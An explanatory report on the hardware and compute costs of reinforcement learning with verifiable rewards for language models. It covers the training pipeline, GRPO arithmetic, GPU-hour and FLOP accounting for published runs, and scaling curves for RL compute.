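# Compute requirements of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and the role of hardware

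## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works and which hardware each step uses

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a large language model on its own attempts at tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a programming exercise with a test suite. It is part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pre-training has taught it to predict text from a large corpus. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open post-training methods, introduced the name. Reinforcement learning for language models usually relied on a reward model, a second neural network that scores answers, which RLVR replaces with a checking program. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention to RLVR with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training on checkable problems alone raised one of its models' scores from 15.6% to 77.9%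 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

People who follow the field disagree about what hardware this takes. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the semiconductor analysis firm SemiAnalysis, attributes the major recent gains in capability to more computing power for reinforcement learning (RL). Its main example is OpenAI, which SemiAnalysis says built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model. On this view, the method needs many accelerators, the chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI (mostly Nvidia's GPUs). Liu, Frye and Walters (2026), in *Reinforcement learning is an infrastructure problem*, write instead that "the present bottleneck of RL is infrastructure", meaning the software and machines that keep the GPUs supplied with work. Their employer, Modal, sells that infrastructure. Wong and Patel (2026), in *CPUs are Back*, report that leading AI laboratories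 are running out of CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. They cite a Microsoft site for OpenAI where a 48-megawatt building of CPUs and storage supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster. The GPUs still draw about six times as much power as that building, and its 48 megawatts include the storage.

These claims could all be true, because a component can delay a training run while accounting for little of its cost, and a cheap component can still be impossible to buy in a given quarter.

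Which hardware RLVR depends on matters for US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. If RLVR depends mainly on the number and quality of GPUs, the controls directly affect Chinese reasoning models. If engineering and CPU servers matter more, a developer with worse chips can catch up more easily. ChinaTalk's article *Ban the H20*, named after a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, argues that the controls focus on training and overlook inference, the running of a model to produce answers. RLVR training includes inference, since the model has to produce answers throughout the process.

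### From the prompt to the reward

In a bug-fixing problem, for example, the prompt contains a description of the fault and the faulty source code. Unit tests, at least some of which the faulty code fails, are used to check whether a fix works. DeepSeek collected 8,000 such problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The training data need not include a correct solution for the model to copy.

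The prompt goes to the generator, which consists of the GPUs and inference software that produce rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, and here the generator makes 16. They differ because the software draws each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from the probabilities the model assigns. The generator produces the tokens of a rollout one at a time, and for each token the GPU has to reread the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) from its memory. The GPU does little arithmetic for each byte it reads, so memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its own memory, usually limits its speed and leaves its arithmetic units partly idle.

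Each time a GPU reads the weights, it can use them for many rollouts, so running many at once is more efficient. GPU memory limits how many can run, because each unfinished rollout keeps a KV cache there, which stores intermediate values for earlier tokens so the GPU doesn't have to compute them again. As a rule of thumb, *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) suggests subtracting the weights and working values from the generator's memory, calculating how many tokens of cache fit in the rest, and dividing by the average rollout length. If the average length doubles, half as many rollouts fit. Reasoning models also produce long rollouts. DeepSeek capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens and raised the cap to 65,536 later in the same run.

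Each finished attempt goes to the environment, the program that presents the task and returns a reward. For the bug fix, the environment opens a sandbox (an isolated container or small virtual machine), applies the proposed change and runs the tests. These steps use CPU cores, ordinary memory and disks. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this stage needs no model in GPU memory but tends to take a long time, so DeepSeek ran it in parallel with the GPU stages. The reward is 1 if the attempt passes every test and 0 otherwise, though some environments instead use the fraction of tests passed.

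### The advantage, and groups that teach nothing

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts pass. The algorithm now has to turn sixteen ones and zeros into instructions about which attempts to make more likely. Most openly published models use some variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO gives each rollout *i* an advantage, its reward measured against the rest of its group:

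Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here the mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A passing rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and a failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The four positive and twelve negative advantages sum to zero. If only one rollout had passed, its advantage would have been +3.87 and each of the others would have received −0.26, so a rare success has a larger effect on the model's update. Dividing by the standard deviation seems to matter less than subtracting the mean. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all, and found similar performance from all three.

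This arithmetic takes very little computation, but the choice of algorithm affects how much hardware training needs. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a value model alongside the main one to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the value model is typically about as large as the model being trained, with similar demands on memory and computation. GRPO replaces the value model's prediction with the average reward of a group of rollouts, so it needs several rollouts of every prompt.

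The advantage calculation also needs a mix of passes and failures. If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so Khatri and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to keep the fraction defined. The advantage multiplies everything that the reward contributes to the update, so such a group contributes nothing, even though the generator has written 16 attempts and the sandboxes have run 16 sets of tests.

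If the model has probability *p* of solving a problem in one try, all 16 rollouts agree with probability p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶. That is about 1% at p = 0.25, 44% at 0.95, and 85% at 0.99. A fixed set of problems therefore yields less training signal as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows the share of all-correct prompts rising steadily during training. When Chen and colleagues trained GLM-5, an open Chinese model, on coding tasks that were too easy for it, every rollout passed on an average of 55% of the problems. With 32 problems and 16 rollouts each, that comes to about 280 of 512 rollouts with no training signal.

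Under some versions of GRPO, problems that a model always solves or always fails can still change its weights. These versions include a KL term, a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which applies whatever the rewards are. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect by training on 190 mathematics problems on which a small model had either passed or failed all 512 attempts. The KL term dominated the updates, so the weights changed in ways unrelated to solving problems. *DAPO* omits the term.

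The remedy in *DAPO* is to keep sampling prompts until every group in the batch has mixed results. With this added to the method's other changes, the AIME score rose from 42 to 50. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this filter finds the useless groups only after generating them, and proposes predicting each prompt's difficulty beforehand. *DAPO* argues that extra shorter rollouts need not slow training where the whole system already waits for the longest ones, but they still add computation.

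### The update and the new weights

The rollouts and their advantages go to the trainer, the GPUs and software that change the weights. The rollouts are already written, so the trainer can process all the tokens in each one in parallel. It therefore does far more arithmetic than the generator for each byte it reads from memory. For each token, the trainer divides the token's probability under the current weights by its probability under the weights that generated it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Clipping limits how much one batch can change the weights. In *DAPO*, a token in a successful rollout gets no further credit once the ratio passes 1.28, and a token in a failed rollout gets no further penalty once the ratio falls below 0.8. The trainer uses the result to compute the gradient, the direction in which to change each weight. DeepSeek combined 512 rollouts from 32 problems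 in each update.

The trainer's memory has to hold the weights, their gradients, the intermediate values of the calculation and the optimizer states, which are running averages that steady the updates. No single GPU has enough memory to do this for a large model. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights, they spread the trainer over 64 GPUs and moved the optimizer states into CPU memory. GPUs that share a model exchange partial results throughout the update, so the network between them has to be fast.

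The network then carries the new weights to the generator. Liu and colleagues calculate that sending GLM 4.7's 717 gigabytes of weights takes 115 seconds over a connection of 50 gigabits a second and 1.8 seconds over a cluster network of 3.2 terabits a second. Both are best cases, because they divided size by nominal speed. Once the weights arrive, the generator starts on the next prompts. In asynchronous training, it does not stop for the update.

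### GPU-hours, FLOP and MFU

Developers report the size of their runs in GPU-hours or FLOPs, which have no fixed conversion rate. A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, regardless of how much computation it does. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, so FLOPs count the arithmetic actually performed. The two units are related by model FLOP utilization (MFU), which is the useful arithmetic done as a share of the hardware's theoretical peak.

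The trainer in the Qwen3-235B run reached an MFU of 10.5%. It used H200 GPUs, whose rated peak is close to 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so one GPU-hour yielded about 10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 0.105 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 40%, a plausible MFU for well-tuned pre-training, the same chip would deliver 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, almost four times as much. At that rate, 17 GPUs would do the work of the trainer's 64.

Idle time widens the gap. In the GLM-5 run, the trainer's 128 GPUs were idle 74% of the time, so about 95 of every 128 GPU-hours did no training. The amount of compute in a GPU-hour also depends on the chip. Khatri and colleagues put DeepSeek's R1-Zero run at 100,000 GPU-hours, the same as their own largest run, but DeepSeek used H800s and they used the newer and much faster GB200s. A low MFU does not prove bad engineering, because a generator that spends its time reading memory will have a low MFU even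 with excellent software.

### Single-answer and agentic tasks

Much of the published research uses single-answer tasks, in which the model writes one response and a program compares the result with a known answer. *DAPO* rewrote its mathematics problems so that every answer was an integer, which is easy to parse. If the original answer was an expression in *a*, *b* and *c*, the new question might ask for *a* + *b* + *c*. *DAPO* sampled 512 prompts with 16 responses each, and a CPU can easily check the resulting 8,192 integers. Nearly all the hardware in such a run is GPUs and the network between them.

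In an agentic task, the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The bug fix can also be set up this way, by giving the model access to the repository and a command line instead of putting the faulty code in the prompt. The model then searches the files, runs a test, edits a function and runs the test again. It stops generating text while a CPU runs each command, and the sandbox has to preserve the edited files between commands. *ARL-Tangram* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system built at Peking University and Xiaomi to manage such resources, lists CPUs, storage, network capacity and sometimes additional GPUs among the resources that tool calls use. An agent that searches the web also uses up its quota of requests to outside services.

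Tool calls also add to the GPUs' work. The output of every command enters the model's context, so the KV cache grows and fewer rollouts fit into memory. The load can also change during a run. In the GLM-5 experiment, the number of tool calls rose from 20 to 51 during training, and the responses between them grew longer.

The argument for CPUs and sandbox engineering therefore depends almost entirely on agentic training, and mathematics runs provide little evidence for or against it. Even agentic coding does not provide conclusive evidence in favour of CPUs, because the GLM-5 run, despite its tool calls, spent most of its generation time on inference, which runs on GPUs.

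## How much accelerator time published RL runs have used

Few developers publish how many GPU-hours their RL runs take, but the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* gives the figures for R1 in a cost table. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model that learned from checkable problems alone, on 512 H800 GPUs (a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market) for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. R1, the more polished model that followed, took about 80 hours on the same GPUs, or 41,000 GPU-hours. Producing examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers, took another 5,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek prices the total of 147,000 GPU-hours at $294,000.

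That price is GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental rate of $2 per GPU-hour, not what DeepSeek actually paid. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume $1.50 to $3 for similar work, which would put the cost of R1 between $220,000 and $441,000.

The table also omits preliminary experiments. DeepSeek tested the method on a model with 30 billion weights, using older A100 GPUs, before using it on one with 660 billion. The largest omission is the accelerator time used to train the base model.

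### R1's share of pre-training

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training V3 took 2,664,000 H800 GPU-hours, a little under two months on 2,048 GPUs. DeepSeek used another 119,000 GPU-hours to extend the length of text the model could handle and 5,000 for post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, V3 cost about $5.6 million. V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million, of which R1 accounts for 5%.

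Khatri and colleagues say R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as V3's pre-training. That matches 100,000 GPU-hours divided by V3's 2,664,000, so the figure is a share of GPU time, although they call it compute. The full 147,000 GPU-hours are 5.5% of V3's pre-training time.

V3's own post-training took far less time than this, at 5,000 hours, or 0.2% of pre-training. DeepSeek gave V3 some of its reasoning ability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case models from the R1 series. The 5,000 hours are far too few to include training those models. A developer can therefore report very little post-training compute for a model whose abilities come partly from a large RL run recorded elsewhere.

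### Larger runs since R1

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, disclosed a bigger run in June 2025. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports three weeks of RL on 512 H800s at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours, two and a half times as many as R1-Zero used. The cost works out to $2.07 per GPU-hour, close to DeepSeek's assumed rate, so the figures are consistent. Some of the run was not RLVR, because MiniMax also trained M1 on creative writing and other tasks that a program cannot check, which another model scored.

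MiniMax attributes the low cost to two design choices. M1 mostly uses a form of attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, that needs less computation. MiniMax calculates that M1 needs about a quarter as much arithmetic as R1 for a response of 100,000 tokens. MiniMax also wrote a new RL algorithm, which matched *DAPO* in half as many training steps in a test on a smaller model. M1 probably got more training out of each GPU-hour than R1 did, so its 258,000 hours are hard to compare directly with DeepSeek's 147,000.

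The $534,700 excludes a large amount of preparation. Before starting RL, MiniMax trained its existing base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, in a mix weighted towards science, code and reasoning. The cost of this stage can be estimated from the model's size. Training takes roughly six FLOP per token for each weight in use, and M1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for any one token (45.9 billion of 456 billion). The continued pre-training therefore took about:

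6 × 45.9 × 10⁹ × 7.5 × 10¹² ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Denain and Wu assume that pre-training reaches an MFU of 15% to 35% on H800s. At those rates, this stage would have needed 1.7 to 3.9 million GPU-hours, six to fifteen times as many as the RL run. This estimate excludes the original pre-training of the base model.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's next major model, gives a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". DeepSeek argues that open models had fallen behind closed ones on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little on post-training, and it presents this budget as a correction.

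The 10% is difficult to convert into GPU-hours, but it most likely means that post-training took more than 266,000, a tenth of the 2,664,000 used for V3's original pre-training. DeepSeek made V3.2 by further training a later version of V3, and may have counted some of that training as pre-training too, which would raise the figure. The ratio could instead refer only to the last stage of pre-training, which covered about 946 billion tokens. At V3's rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, that stage would have taken about 170,000 hours, and a tenth of that is 17,000. This is much less likely, because 17,000 hours is a small fraction of what R1 took and DeepSeek describes the budget as a significant expansion.

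Post-training also includes more than RLVR. DeepSeek first used RL to train separate specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search. It trained a single model on their outputs, then gave that model thousands of further RL steps on a mixture of reasoning, agentic and general tasks. Part of this last stage relied on human preferences, which a program can't check. The 10% figure is a lower limit on post-training as a whole, and RLVR's share of that total is unknown.

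For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek kept the specialists, which it trained with GRPO, but replaced the mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities a teacher model would have given to each possible next token. The GPUs still generate rollouts and update weights, but there is no reward, so a strict count of RL GPU-hours would leave this stage out. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes one software system that handles reasoning RL, agentic RL and on-policy distillation. A single reported total for such a system could cover all three.

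Growth in pre-training also makes the percentages harder to compare. DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, with 49 billion weights active per token. By the six-FLOP rule, this pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴. A developer that kept post-training at 10% for both models would have tripled its post-training compute.

Some developers publish the size of their cluster but not the length of the run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model trained for coding, mathematics and tool use, covers twelve production RL jobs that processed more than 80 million rollouts. The jobs were configured for up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for inference. A cluster with all 10,496 running would use R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours in less than ten hours. These are maximum settings, and the jobs may not have used that many GPUs at once or for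 long. RL clusters have grown to about twenty times the size of DeepSeek's in early 2025, but the total GPU-hours for these jobs can't be calculated from the published figures.

Even a very large model can be trained with RL on a small cluster. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on RL training software, describes a run on GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion weights, using 64 of Nvidia's recent GB300 GPUs. Half of the GPUs generated rollouts and the other half trained the model. A week on that cluster would use 10,752 GPU-hours. The run was a demonstration of the software, so it shows that 64 GPUs are enough to run RL on a model of this size, but not how much training a competitive model needs.

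### Small runs

RL can noticeably change a model for far less than DeepSeek or MiniMax spent if someone else has already paid for pre-training. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the costs of several open projects. The developers of DeepScaleR, which builds on one of DeepSeek's small distilled models, reported using 3,800 A100 GPU-hours at a cost of about $4,500. Open-RS3's developers reported 96 GPU-hours on A40s, which are cheaper and slower than A100s. Some other figures in the comparison are estimates because the developers of some projects, such as Open-Reasoner-Zero, did not publish how long their runs took.

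*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full breakdown of the GPU-hours the Indian company Gnani.AI used to adapt an Nvidia base model, Nemotron 3 Nano, to eight Indian languages. The main phase of continued pre-training took about 25,147 H200 GPU-hours, and two further phases took about 5,000 each. Supervised fine-tuning took about 17,205. The released RL run took 763, which is 2.2% of the continued pre-training total and about a twentieth of the fine-tuning. These figures exclude Nvidia's original pre-training.

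Those 763 hours covered only 40 training steps, but the model improved at mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions. When Raj and colleagues asked it to extract answers from passages in Indian languages, the share it wrongly answered in English also rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, because none of the rewards required it to answer in the language of the question. GPU-hours are therefore a poor guide to how much an RL run changes a model's behaviour.

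The table below lists the runs that have either a GPU-hour figure or a stated share of pre-training. A dagger marks a number calculated from published ones.

| Date | Run | Chips | GPU-hours | Cost | Share of pre-training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1-Zero | 512 H800 | 101,000 | $202,000 | 3.8%† | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| January 2025 | R1-Zero, R1 and fine-tuning data | 512 H800 | 147,000 | $294,000 | 5.5%† | *DeepSeek-R1* |
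| 2025 | DeepScaleR | A100 | 3,800 | about $4,500 | – | *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* |
| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | 512 H800 | 258,000† | $534,700 | 7–16% of continued pre-training† | *MiniMax-M1* |
| 2025 | Largest run in a study of RL scaling | GB200 | 100,000 | – | – | Khatri and colleagues |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, all post-training | – | over 266,000† | over $533,000† | over 10% | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
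| October 2026 | Gnani.AI's released RL run | H200 | 763 | – | 2.2% of continued pre-training† | Raj and colleagues |

The DeepSeek and MiniMax costs are all based on a rental price of about $2 an hour. The V3.2 figure also assumes that DeepSeek meant V3's original pre-training.

### Why equal GPU-hours do not mean equal FLOP

The shares in the table are shares of GPU time. RL's share of the arithmetic is smaller because its MFU is lower. Denain and Wu assume an MFU of 5% to 20% for RL and 15% to 35% for pre-training.

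R1-Zero took 3.8% as many GPU-hours as V3's pre-training but may have used only 0.5% to 2.2% as many FLOP. The H800 has a theoretical peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours would deliver about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP at full speed. At an MFU of 5% to 20%, the run would have performed between 1.8 × 10²² and 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, compared with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3's pre-training.

Even that range may be too narrow. The appendix to Denain and Wu's article assumes a different MFU for RL, with most values between 1% and 10%, which would put R1-Zero's share of the FLOP between 0.1% and 1.1%. Determining the share would require DeepSeek's actual MFU during RL, but the cost table lists only time and money.

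If a laboratory spent as many GPU-hours on RL as on pre-training, with pre-training at 35% utilization and RL at 10%, RL would account for half of the bill but only 22% of the arithmetic. GPU-hours determine what a run costs and how many chips a developer needs, while FLOP are better for comparing a model with others whose training compute is known, or with a legal threshold set in FLOP.

### Closed models

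Khatri and colleagues report, citing OpenAI, that RL compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3 and, citing xAI, that there was a "similar leap" from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Both companies were describing their own products, and neither gave the size of the run. A tenfold increase is compatible with very different amounts of RL compute. It would bring o3's RL to 10% of o1's pre-training compute if o1's RL had used 1%, or to 50% if it had used 5%.

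Totals for these models come only from outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. This is about 85 times the combined rental value of the accelerator time used to train V3 and R1, but the estimate does not separate pre-training from RL.

Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas every earlier GPT model had used more than the one before it. Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. If a developer spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, tripling pre-training would cost an extra $400 million, while tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million. Epoch AI argues that new reasoning methods made tripling post-training at least as useful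 as tripling pre-training, so OpenAI had good reason to focus on post-training.

Epoch AI also estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would match a model that had cost $202 million. This explains how a cheaper model could beat GPT-4.5. Applying the same methods to GPT-4.5 itself should have produced a still better model, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked the time. Scaling up RL takes many experiments and a large supply of suitable tasks, and experiments and rollouts take longer on a bigger model. Meanwhile, competitors were gaining on OpenAI, particularly in coding.

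The explanation fits SemiAnalysis's claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on one base model, since most of the added compute would then have gone into post-training. But it is an inference about OpenAI's decisions, and its numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks. Its $200 million figure for GPT-4.5 also conflicts with a footnote in the same article, where it expects the model to have cost slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million. The comparison covers only the final training runs, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

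Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary, and predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. It cites an estimate that developers could increase RL compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL compute that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would reach 10% after four months and 100% after eight. Beyond that point, RL would be such a large share of training compute that it could grow only about as fast as the whole training budget.

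DeepSeek's published figures show its share growing more slowly, from 5.5% for R1 in January 2025 to more than 10% for V3.2 in December. Because 10% is a minimum, the increase could be larger, but V3.2's share would have to be far above 10% to match the estimate that Epoch AI cites.

### Final runs as a share of research spending

The compute published for a released model covers only the training run that produced it. Developers also use compute for trial runs, failed runs, synthetic data and models they never release. Even small projects use this additional compute. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on an RL algorithm, reports about 1,850 H100 GPU-hours for its published experiments and about 4,500 for the whole project, including preliminary and failed runs. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for a study whose largest run took 100,000. Gnani.AI's 763 hours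 exclude discarded runs, retries and two unreleased lines of RL research.

Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs made up 9.6% of spending on research and development (R&D) compute at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They estimated total R&D compute spending at about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024, and at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai over later twelve-month periods.

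For the two Chinese companies, the totals come from documents they filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of the final runs from the training FLOP of each released model, as listed in Epoch AI's database. They divided the FLOP by the chip's peak speed times an assumed MFU to get GPU time, then multiplied that by an assumed rental price. They matched each spending period with models released about a quarter later, because a company pays for training before it releases the model. To reflect the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for MFU, price and any unknown FLOP counts.

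Several of these assumptions could change the results. A lower MFU raises the estimated cost because the same FLOP take more GPU-hours. The midpoint of the appendix's MFU range for RL is about a third of the midpoint of the main text's range, so using the appendix's range would roughly triple the estimated cost of the RL stages. This matters little for a company whose final runs are nearly all pre-training, but much more for one that does a lot of RL.

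MiniMax's share depends heavily on the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only narrow its training cost to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu treat this as a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's training runs but could not remove the research that went into them. Z.ai's share may be too high because its $216 million covers computing services bought from other companies and excludes research on hardware it owns.

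OpenAI's total is even less certain, because it comes from press reports of its spending. According to Epoch AI, these reports gave $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for a year's depreciation of research computers. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI depreciates its computers over two years, so the $1 billion implies $2 billion of purchases. If OpenAI uses four years instead, the total rises from $5 billion to $7 billion, and the share spent on final runs falls from 9.6% to about 7%.

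The estimates also measure spending, which tracks GPU-hours more closely than FLOP. Denain and Wu note that experiments usually keep GPUs less busy than final runs do, because they involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs. Final runs would therefore make up a larger share of total FLOP than of spending.

None of these problems seems large enough to overturn the main finding that final runs take less than half of the money at all three companies. The differences between the companies are much weaker evidence. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because those companies can copy what worked for others and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three cases.

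The shares also do not separate RL from pre-training, because a final run in this analysis includes both and the remaining 77% to 90% includes RL experiments, among other things. MiniMax's RL run for M1, though, cost $534,700, which is less than 0.4% of the $141 million the company spent on R&D compute in the twelve months to September 2025.

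## What additional RL compute buys

A longer RL run usually produces a better model, but each extra GPU-hour adds less than the one before. The most detailed public measurements of this come from the 400,000 GPU-hour study by Khatri and colleagues. They tested design choices on a model with 8 billion weights, combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, and used it for their largest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 17 billion weights active per token, for about 50,000 GPU-hours.

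Most of the training used about 53,000 mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 of these for validation. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each validation problem 16 times. Its score was its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeeded.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues fitted the scores with this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

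C is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point. R₀ is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, because the fraction is then 1/(1 + 1). B sets how steeply the pass rate rises around that point.

To forecast the 100,000-hour run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the first 1,500 because early training is erratic. This gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. The model therefore made half of its gain in about 10,900 GPU-hours. Reaching 90% of the gain requires (C / C_mid)^B to equal 9, so:

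C = C_mid × 9^(1/B) = 10,909 × 3.64 ≈ 39,700 GPU-hours

Reaching 99% of the gain would take about 163,000 GPU-hours, well beyond the end of the run. The first half of the gain takes 10,900 GPU-hours, the next 40% takes another 28,800, and the next 9% would take another 123,000.

The scores in the second half of the run stayed close to the forecast, but this is a weak test of the curve's exact shape because the predicted change was so small. According to the curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000, so the second 50,000 hours added at most three percentage points to the pass rate, even if the model had started from zero. Khatri and colleagues estimate a margin of error of two points on the ceiling, based on three repeated runs.

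The recipe stayed stable, which is not guaranteed. A version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more rollouts hit the length limit. With a recipe like that, extra compute can make the model worse.

The predicted ceiling also depends on the choice of curve. A power law, the form researchers usually fit to pre-training, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same 50,000 hours, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem on every attempt. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours instead of the first 1,500 changed that prediction to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the plateau, deriving it from the dynamics of GRPO training instead of fitting it. The paper's mathematical model closely matched training rewards for three language models.

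### Raising the ceiling and reaching it sooner

The table gives the values that Khatri and colleagues fitted for several ScaleRL runs. A dagger marks a column calculated from the others.

| Run | Ceiling A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) | GPU-hours to 90% of the gain† |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 8,000 |
| 8B model, longer attempts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 36,000 |
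| 8B model, larger batches (2,048 rollouts instead of 768) | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 40,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | 16,000 |
| 8B model trained on mathematics and code: mathematics score | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 | 8,500 |
| The same run: code score | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 | 12,600 |

Longer attempts and larger batches each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but training then took four to five times as many GPU-hours to reach 90% of the model's gain. Both changes look worse early in training, so a developer who tested them only in short runs would wrongly reject them.

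Model size had a larger effect. Scout overtook the 8B model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute. That comparison leaves out pre-training, which usually takes more compute for a larger model.

Two changes to the algorithm also raised the ceiling. The first was higher numerical precision in the model's output layer. The generator and the trainer run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical weights. These differences distort the ratio that the trainer uses to weight each token. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the output layer of both the generator and the trainer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

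The second was the loss, the formula that turns advantages into an update. CISPO, the algorithm that MiniMax wrote for M1, caps the ratio but, unlike *DAPO*'s loss, lets a token keep contributing after it passes the clipping limit. CISPO and GSPO, another alternative, both reached a substantially higher ceiling than *DAPO*'s loss.

Other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages and how to average the loss over tokens and rollouts, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues are inconsistent about two more, the order of training problems and the method of asynchronous training. In their abstract, they say both affect only efficiency, but elsewhere they report that dropping problems the model already solves raised the ceiling, and that the asynchronous method can change it too.

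How much a choice affects the ceiling also depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, and every version reached nearly the same ceiling. Going back to *DAPO*'s loss mostly slowed training, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. The precision fix made little difference to the 8B model in this test, though it still helped Scout. A developer may therefore gain far more from fixing a weak recipe than from buying GPU-hours, but this advantage shrinks as the recipe improves.

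### What the ceiling applies to

The 0.645 ceiling comes from one model, one recipe and one set of problems. The 100,000-hour run took 7,400 steps, or roughly 18 passes through the training problems. Repetition alone may not explain the plateau. *Learning from Less* (2026) describes an earlier study of models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, in which up to 25 passes over the same data worked almost as well as fresh data.

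A pass rate also cannot exceed 1, and every curve of this form levels off, so the fit cannot show whether the model would keep improving on harder problems. The validation problems come from the same collection as the training problems, which makes the score easier to predict but less informative about other tasks. In runs with small batches, the validation score kept rising after scores on separate benchmarks had stopped improving.

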